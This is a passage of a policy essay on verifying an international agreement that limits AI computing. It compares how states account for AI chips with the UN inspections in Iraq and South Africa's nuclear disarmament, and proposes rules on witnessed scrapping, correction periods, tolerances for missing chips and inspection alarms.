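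Earlier estimates were no more precise. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone. Some of the evidence came from 132 online listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, where the quantities sellers mentioned implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS (2025) called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they do not have, and more than one seller can advertise the same chips.

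Outsiders made all these estimates, and the Chinese government may know more. But it may not know everything, because a company that bought smuggled chips has good reason to keep them out of its books. Declaring them could expose its suppliers to American prosecutors and cut off its next delivery. Like Iraq in early 1992, the company could not tell the truth without revealing what it had done before. A government that passed on its companies' figures in good faith would then submit a false declaration.

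### Resale, failure and scrapping

Chips become harder to follow after the first sale. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, says nobody knows exactly how many chips have been diverted to unauthorised countries. It recommends that a single body know where each chip is supposed to be, even after the chip has changed hands several times. That body could be the US export-control agency, the chip designers or a trusted third party. It would check locations by exchanging signals with the chips and send inspectors to investigate anything suspicious. CSET thinks this would help enforcement at a reasonable cost, but warns that policymakers have given too little attention to the approach's shortcomings.

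Most chip tracking is still only planned. The Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to track their advanced chips, is a bill before Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Nvidia has said it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology. Neither step would recover the history of a chip that passed through three owners in 2023 if one of them has since gone bankrupt and lost its files.

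Renting can also make an honest declaration look incomplete. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 9 million were commercially available to rent. A Chinese company can train a model on chips in Malaysia without owning or importing any. Those chips belong in Malaysia's count, but an intelligence agency that estimates China's capacity from what Chinese companies can do might conclude that China has more chips than it declared.

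Companies publish much less about the chips they lose than about the chips they buy. Some chips fail, and the maker may replace them under warranty. If a data centre logs the replacement as a new purchase and forgets to log the return, its books show one more chip than it has. Owners also retire working chips when newer ones do the same job with less electricity. They may sell the old chips, strip them for parts or send them to a recycler who weighs the scrap but does not list serial numbers.

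Before an agreement exists, chip owners have little reason to keep detailed records of the chips they scrap. If a cloud company scrapped chips in 2024 just to clear space, an inspector ten years later might find much the same evidence as Iraq left when it secretly destroyed its munitions to deceive inspectors: a claim of destruction, an incomplete file and some shredded metal.

### Chips still in use

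Chips that are still running should be the easiest to count. In the low-tech version of Scher and Thiergart's scheme, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Most chips are probably in large buildings that are hard to overlook. A national total also has to include those in university laboratories, small companies, warehouses and delivery trucks. Some are in military and intelligence facilities, which an honest state might refuse to open for reasons unrelated to the agreement. When Iraq kept inspectors out for such reasons, outsiders assumed it was hiding weapons.

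Counting the chips also does not establish what they were used for. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its work and shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained to hide a forbidden training run. This second account would have gaps too. Suppose a state has 820,000 chips installed, and its operators can account for 97% of their time over three months. The other 3%, which may come from lost logs or crashed jobs, equals 24,600 chips running full-time for those three months.

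### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a state has acquired 1,000,000 AI chips, and inspectors count 820,000 in place. The state says it scrapped the remaining 180,000, most of them before the agreement.

| Item (invented figures) | Chips |
|---|---|
| Acquired | 1,000,000 |
| Counted in place | 820,000 |
| Scrapped, according to the state | 180,000 |
| Scrapped, with documents | 120,000 |
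| **Gap** | **60,000** |

The state's own figures balance exactly, as Iraq's nearly did in 1996, but inspectors can confirm only two thirds of the scrapping it reports. That is still a larger share than in Iraq, where UNSCOM accepted the claimed destruction of less than half of the chemical munitions that Iraq said it had destroyed in secret.

To see why a rival might worry, suppose that all 60,000 chips still exist and work together. Each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and developers typically get about 40% of that in practice. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds. The total is then

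**60,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations**

This is about nine times Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for training GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023. The gap looks less alarming beside newer models such as xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which the missing chips would need about eight months to perform. A state using these chips secretly could not overtake the leading developers in one season, but it could still train a very capable model.

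The result also depends on which chips are missing. Owners usually scrap their oldest chips first, so the chips missing from an honest state's accounts would probably be mostly slow ones.

| Unexplained chips (invented) | Operations in 90 days | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 at H100 speed | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 9 times |
| 60,000 at three tenths of that speed | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | Nearly 3 times |
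| 5,000 at H100 speed | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | About three quarters |

The last row is closest to the scale that Baker and colleagues want to detect, which is thousands of chips running for months. In a stock of a million, 5,000 chips is half of one percent, so a 1% error in the purchase records would be twice as large. A national account would have to be extremely accurate to rule out a forbidden project by arithmetic alone. The uncertainty about smuggling into China is more than twenty times the size of the invented gap.

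Smuggled chips can also make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose that 30,000 of the 820,000 chips the inspectors counted had entered the country without the government's knowledge. Then only 790,000 of the recorded chips are still in place, and with 120,000 documented as scrapped, 90,000 are unexplained. Inspectors who compared only the totals would find a gap of 60,000. If they checked serial numbers, they would find both the 30,000 unrecorded chips and the larger gap, and the honest government would have to explain both.

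Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate with verification, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That rule is sensible for a government that refuses to let inspectors in, but it would be harsh for one that opens every building and cannot find a recycler's receipts from 2024. The United States blurred this distinction in 2002, when it treated the gaps in Iraq's final declaration as deliberate omissions.

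### Where chips are easier to account for than Iraq's weapons

Serial numbers are the best reason to expect a better result than UNSCOM's. Inspectors used numbered engine parts to confirm that Iraq had destroyed nearly all of its hidden imported missiles, but they could not do this for the rockets Iraq had melted into ingots. An AI chip can carry its own serial number, so a recycler who recorded the numbers would leave evidence much closer to the engine parts than to the ingots.

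The small number of chipmakers should also help. UNSCOM had to ask foreign suppliers about old sales and often got no answer. A few companies design most of the world's AI chips, and they have good commercial reasons to know what they sold. But the companies with the best records of China's chips are American. Chinese officials might suspect them of inflating the count, and American officials would be just as suspicious of figures from Chinese chipmakers. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could legally buy because they were trying to build up their own supply. If they succeed, more of the account will depend on figures from the state under inspection and its own industry.

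Chips also remain after they have trained a model, so a chip account has no equivalent of the munitions Iraq said it had used up in the 1980s, a claim inspectors could not check. Hidden chips are useful only while they run, and unlike buried shells, they need a lot of electricity. At their maximum rating of 700 watts each, 60,000 H100 chips would draw 42 megawatts before cooling.

### Where chips are harder

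The most obvious difficulty is that there are so many chips and most of them are legal. Iraq had imported fewer than a thousand long-range missiles, and any that inspectors found hidden was a violation. Private owners use AI chips for ordinary work in offices, universities and data centres all over the world. Finding 5,000 of them in a warehouse would be little evidence of a violation until someone had checked them against the register, and even a mismatch might be the owner's innocent mistake.

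Chip turnover would keep creating new gaps. Iraq kept poor records of its old arsenal, but it added nothing to that arsenal after 1991. A state that uses AI chips keeps buying new ones and discarding others. If a country with a million chips replaced a fifth of them every year, and 3% of the discarded ones lacked proper records, it would add 6,000 unexplained chips annually. A project using that many chips might already be large enough for an agreement to forbid.

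The same gap can also become more dangerous with time. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, and Scher and Thiergart list this progress among the main difficulties for verification. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, for example, a tolerable gap of 5,000 chips would after two years be as worrying as a gap of 20,000 was at the start. But old chips wear out, which reduces the danger, much as any biological agent left in Iraq would probably have decayed.

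### What suspicion could lead to

Iraq also had less bargaining power than the likely parties to a chip agreement. The Security Council imposed inspection terms after Iraq's defeat, and Iraq had little say over what would count as proof. The United States and China would negotiate as nuclear powers, and each could insist on terms it could meet. Both would also have gaps in their own accounts. Chips smuggled to China are missing from the places where American companies thought they had gone, so Washington would have its own reasons not to treat every discrepancy as cheating.

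An invasion like the one Iraq suffered is therefore very unlikely between them, but a gap in the chip accounts could still destroy the agreement. The previous section's threshold, the loss from acting divided by the loss prevented, applies to leaving an agreement as well as to war. Suppose, in invented units, that a state would lose 200 from the other side's undetected breach and 10 from leaving the agreement. It should leave once it thinks a breach is more than 5% likely. If it would lose 10,000 from war, no amount of suspicion could justify attacking. Leaving is a much milder punishment than invasion, but it takes less suspicion to trigger it.

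The calculation would be different for a smaller country that had joined under pressure from both powers. Those powers could cut off its chip supply or impose sanctions with little harm to themselves, and the country might have no more influence over the standard of proof than Iraq had.

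## How an agreement could protect a state that has complied

South Africa also destroyed its weapons in secret, along with most of the records, but other governments believed it had disarmed. Its case suggests that a state can make up for poor records, and it also suggests what else the state would need.

### Why other governments believed South Africa

Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, describes the inspections in South Africa, in which he took part. He was the only nuclear weapons engineer on the IAEA's staff, and he also inspected in Iraq. By his account, South Africa built seven nuclear devices and had dismantled them by 1991. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that year and declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium, the material for bombs, but it did not have to explain why it had made the uranium. According to Forden, the inspectors had suspicions but kept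 quiet about them. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that the uranium had come from a weapons programme, which he had ended.

South Africa then invited the IAEA to visit any site connected with the programme, and granted every request to see other places. The two sides had agreed beforehand that the inspectors would not investigate foreign suppliers, because that could lead to prosecutions, or ask about the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the bombs. Kelley thought that neither restriction hindered the inspectors.

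The IAEA tried to draw up a national balance for the uranium but gave up, partly because an unexpectedly large amount had stuck inside the enrichment equipment. It relied instead on the plant's surviving daily operating logs and on fragments of the bombs' non-nuclear parts, both of which matched South Africa's account. Inspectors also found unexpected enriched uranium at a test site and traced it to contamination in a workshop. A similar find in Iraq would probably have started a long dispute.

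Kelley's investigation of South Africa's weapons took about 30 working days in the field, and within six months the inspectors understood the main facts. The IAEA did not formally conclude that all the uranium was accounted for until 2010, and it was still measuring some of the waste in 2012. Meanwhile, other governments treated the remaining doubt as an accounting problem and even let South Africa keep hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium under inspection.

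Openness was only part of the reason. South Africa had broken no agreement with the IAEA, so it had no series of false declarations to retract. Apartheid was ending, and other governments wanted the new South Africa to succeed. Libya also cooperated when it gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, but it had to surrender even a single cylinder of uranium gas. Good rules can compensate for missing records, but they are unlikely to help much when another government has already decided not to believe the findings.

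Iraq's failures suggest five rules for a chip agreement. Researchers have published versions of some, and the rest are inferences from the Iraqi and South African cases.

| Rule | Failure in Iraq | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Scrap chips only in front of witnesses, record serial numbers and keep some remains | Iraq destroyed weapons unseen and melted the remains | Published for chips, except for keeping remains |
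| Let states correct early errors without penalty | Each admission gave others a new reason to distrust Iraq | Inferred |
| Agree beforehand how many missing chips to tolerate | Nobody had said how large a gap was acceptable | Mostly inferred |
| Let other evidence clear a state with poor records | Searches that found nothing did little to offset missing records | Methods published; this use of them inferred |
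| Set out the steps from a gap to punishment, and a way to close the case | One government could keep the case open indefinitely | Steps published; way to close inferred |

### Scrapping chips in front of witnesses

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with the most detailed version of the first rule. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Under the draft, a broken or surplus chip counts as working until an international technical body certifies its destruction. Owners may not destroy chips unsupervised or sell the parts without permission. Each state has 120 days to submit a register of its larger groups of chips, with serial numbers where they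 exist, and must update it every 90 days.

Other proposals would start the record earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a registry that follows each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that inspectors compare the registry with factory output, customs papers and purchase records, so that the record does not depend only on the state under inspection.

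One lesson from Iraq is to keep some of the remains of whatever is destroyed. UN inspectors there stopped keeping track of wreckage once they had destroyed something. Kelley recalls that they later asked the Iraqis about a building their own teams had blown up, and the Iraqis replied that the inspectors must have known what it was. With chips, inspectors could read the serial numbers, watch the shredding and store a random sample of the remains in case a later team wanted to test it.

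The burden looks manageable. A country that has a million chips and replaces a fifth of them each year scraps 200,000 a year. If inspectors witnessed the scrapping of 5,000 at a time, they would make 40 visits a year, and owners would have to store dead chips between visits. A cheat could still copy the serial numbers of working chips onto dead ones and keep the working chips. The stored samples would make that riskier but wouldn't rule it out.

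A larger weakness is that witnesses cannot confirm destruction that happened before the agreement began. The draft's article on chips has no rule for chips that owners had already scrapped by then. If these also count as working until someone certifies their destruction, an honest state would start out much as Iraq did in 1992, presumed to hold whatever it could not prove it had destroyed.

### A period for correcting mistakes

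If Iraq had been given until the end of 1991 to correct its false April declaration without penalty, it would have had one less reason to destroy its weapons in secret. It would probably still have hidden its biological programme, which it wanted to keep.

A chip agreement could give states a year after the first register to add chips and correct figures without any of these changes counting as a violation. The draft treaty requires regular updates, but its article on chips does not protect a state whose update reveals an earlier mistake.

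Companies that bought smuggled chips, and their suppliers, would also need protection. South Africa's exception for foreign suppliers is a useful precedent because it let inspectors establish what the country had made without finding out who had helped. Such protection would be somewhat unfair to companies that obeyed the export rules, since their competitors would keep illegal chips, and smugglers might start to expect another amnesty.

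A correction period lets a state escape punishment for lying, which critics could fairly call a reward. But the state loses what it lied to protect, because its hidden chips go on the register and come under monitoring. To limit the reward, the amnesty could cover false statements but not forbidden training, end on a fixed date, and exclude anything inspectors found first. The last condition matters most, because Iraq tended to admit only what it thought others already knew.

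None of this helps if the state does not trust the promise. Iraq's leaders came to doubt that disclosure would bring relief. A government that expects its rivals to use its corrections against it will keep quiet, whatever the agreement says.

### A tolerance for missing chips

The draft treaty does not set a tolerance for missing chips, but it does leave small groups of chips unmonitored, and its reasoning can be adapted. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would need about two years to do that much work, so they let owners keep up to 16 outside monitored sites. For missing chips, the equivalent would be

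**Tolerable gap = smallest forbidden training run ÷ operations one chip can do before inspectors would notice**

Under the previous section's assumptions, an H100 performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. If inspectors would notice a secret project within that time, the tolerance depends on the limit as follows.

| Smallest forbidden run (operations) | Tolerable gap (H100 chips) |
|---|---|
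| 10²⁴ | 320 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 |

If a project could stay hidden for a year, each figure would fall to about a quarter of its value. An honest state with a million chips could lose track of several thousand a year through ordinary carelessness, which is many times the tolerance in the first row. Under the draft treaty's limit, inspectors could hardly ever clear a large country by counting its chips and would have to rely mainly on other evidence.

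The tolerance would also have to shrink. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds every year. If negotiators lowered the limit to match, a tolerance of 32,000 chips would drop to about 3,600 after two years. States would need to know the schedule in advance, or an honest state could breach the agreement without losing another chip.

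Any tolerance leaves some room for cheating, because a state with perfect records could hide the full amount allowed and blame clerical errors. The formula limits the damage by keeping that amount too small to finish a forbidden run in time. Baker and colleagues also suggest a buffer, such as halving the thresholds, because a state might combine small violations of different kinds, such as using hidden chips together with unrecorded time on declared ones. Several states might also pool their allowances, and a tolerance set separately for each country would not account for that.

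Gaps will occur whether or not an agreement sets a figure for the largest acceptable gap. If it sets none, governments will decide what is acceptable after they see the gap, when they already know which state they would be accusing.

### Evidence that could clear a state with poor records

Iraq's own files provided some of the best evidence in its favour shortly before the war. In early 2003 nuclear inspectors searched the offices of Baghdad trading companies that had handled military imports. According to Kelley, the specifications for the disputed aluminium tubes exactly matched the casing of an Italian rocket, and some suspicious magnets turned out to be for loudspeakers. These papers were more convincing than a declaration because the companies had written them to do business, not to persuade inspectors.

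The search also protected Iraq against tampering. French specialists copied each computer drive twice and left one sealed copy with the Iraqis. They also calculated a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single bit. Inspectors could copy and fingerprint a data centre's logs in the same way.

For chips, the most useful independent evidence is probably electricity use. Baker and colleagues describe sensors that would measure a declared data centre's power use to check whether it fits the work reported. Scher and Thiergart suggest analysing the power grid to look for undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. If so, a state hiding 60,000 chips would have to split them among at least seven smaller sites, each with its own staff, suppliers and electricity supply. If inspectors searched and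 interviewed widely and found no trace of such sites, lost paperwork would become a much better explanation for the gap.

Power use is much less helpful for detecting small numbers of chips. A group of 320 H100s draws less than a quarter of a megawatt, and chips stored in a warehouse draw nothing. A state could switch stored chips on if the agreement collapsed, so a search that found nothing would need to be repeated.

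The agreement should also specify in advance which searches would make up for missing documents if they found nothing. Otherwise a suspicious government could treat every empty building as proof of good concealment, as some analysts did with Iraq.

### From an unexplained gap to a closed case

Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. They could then investigate a particular company or site, or demand more intrusive checks. In extreme cases they could have the state switch off some of its computing clusters, and partial penalties would come last.

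These steps need deadlines, because a secret training run could otherwise finish before they are complete. If a state had two weeks to answer and inspectors then had four weeks to investigate, the inspectors could demand a pause after 42 days, less than halfway through a 90-day run. The pause is the most expensive step for an honest state, because its companies would lose income and customers, possibly over a filing error.

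Iraq had no reliable way to close its case, because the United States could veto any finding that it had disarmed. Kelley writes that as late as 2003 Washington pressed the nuclear inspectors to say there were still "unsettled issues". The issues it chose were minor and unlikely ever to be resolved.

The draft treaty could have the same problem. Its governing council, initially made up of the United States and China, decides by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body. If closing a case required the council's approval, the accuser could keep it open for years. It would be safer for the technical body to list the important questions at the start and close the case once the state had answered them or the agreed searches had found nothing. A reasonable test would be Forden's standard for South Africa and Iraq, which is a coherent account that inspectors have tried and failed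 to contradict.

The case should then stay closed unless someone brings new evidence that meets a set standard. In 1992 informants claimed that Iraq had buried enriched uranium in graveyards, although this did not fit what inspectors knew about Iraq's technology. Critics still used tips like this to argue that the inspectors had not followed every lead. A powerful state could ignore a finding that the case was closed, but it would have to reject the finding openly and could no longer claim that the inspections were incomplete.

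### Where to set the alarm

Somebody also has to decide when a gap is large enough to start this process. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a study of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, found that governments have tended not to demand special inspections of a violator with a powerful patron. It therefore proposes an inspectorate that would monitor data such as power use and chip exports, with automatic triggers for inspections, but leaves open how sensitive the triggers should be.

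Suppose that honest states have an average of 6,000 unexplained chips, with a standard deviation of 2,000. Cheating states each hide another 5,000, so they average 11,000, with the same standard deviation. The counts in both groups follow a bell curve. Inspectors carry out 100 yearly reviews, five of them of cheating states.

| Alarm sounds above | Cheats caught, out of 5 | Honest states accused, out of 95 | Share of alarms that are correct |
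|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 chips | 4.9 | 29.3 | 14% |
| 9,000 chips | 4.2 | 6.3 | 40% |
| 11,000 chips | 2.5 | 0.6 | 81% |

In the middle row, the alarm is one and a half standard deviations above the average for honest states, so 6.7% of them exceed it by chance. It is also one standard deviation below the average for cheating states, so it catches 84% of them. Lowering the alarm to 7,000 catches almost every cheating state, but about six out of seven accusations are then false.

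An honest state's risk of being falsely accused also grows over time. With the alarm set at 9,000 and independent errors each year, the state has a 50% chance of at least one false accusation within ten years. If its gap instead carries over from year to year, an unlucky state could set off the alarm at every review.

A second check improves both results. Suppose that the alarm sounds at 7,000 but only starts an investigation, which clears 90% of honest states and mistakenly clears 20% of cheats. Inspectors would then accuse 2.9 honest states and 3.9 cheats. That is fewer than half as many false accusations as with a single alarm at 9,000, with only slightly more cheats missed. This is the best argument for having an alarm lead to questions before punishment. The second check must draw on different evidence, since inspectors who reread the same bad records would repeat their mistake. They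 would also have to investigate about 34 cases for every 100 reviews.

### What inspectors would learn besides compliance

Thorough investigations need access, which can endanger the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman argued that Iraq could not safely allow as much inspection as other states needed to feel secure. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) presents this problem as the first of three warnings from arms control for AI agreements. The same computing cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, so an inspector who checks the size of a training run could also learn how quickly the state can mobilise its computing power and which buildings matter most in a war.

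Daley also warns that better monitoring can mean better spying. Software that can detect a forbidden run can also combine harmless-looking reports with satellite images, power use and job advertisements to work out a laboratory's plans. The inspected state has to worry about future software too, because its rivals can keep the data.

He therefore wants agreements to meet a standard he calls "filterability". The inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, and the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else. Baker and colleagues describe secure computers that could test a model and release little more than a pass-or-fail result. Both ideas are promising, but Daley acknowledges that nobody has shown they would work against a determined state.

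South Africa used the simpler method of declaring two subjects off limits. That worked because inspectors could answer their main question without examining either subject. A secret military data centre would be harder to exclude, since it might contain the missing chips. As a compromise, a state could let inspectors count the chips and measure the power supply without seeing what the chips were doing. This would still reveal how much computing power its military had, and some governments would refuse.

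### Who decides how much doubt is acceptable

The third warning comes from Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. As Daley summarises her argument, technical evidence can reduce doubt, but politicians decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven, though seismologists had set neither number. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

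American opponents of a complete ban on nuclear tests pointed out that a cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but the opponents assumed it would be easy when nobody knew how hard it would be. Daley expects critics of limits on AI training to argue similarly, presenting every imaginable evasion as proof that an agreement is worthless.

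He also thinks the three problems make each other worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the state more afraid of spying.

Even if the standard of proof is political, written rules can help, mainly because Washington and Beijing would choose the tolerance and the alarm before either knew whose records would fail first. Both are likely to have gaps in their records, so each has some reason to want a standard that an honest state can meet. That reason is weaker for a government that is very confident in its own records. It does not apply to a government that expects to win a lasting advantage from being first to build the most powerful AI, which Daley says would have little reason to accept monitoring at all.

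Daley recommends that governments that want an agreement jointly test claims about evasion before those claims become negotiating positions. A panel trusted by both sides would try to cheat the proposed system and report how often it succeeded, without publishing its methods. Scientists from many countries spent two decades on comparable work for the later treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley thinks AI is changing too fast for that, and suggests short rounds of testing that could start unofficially.
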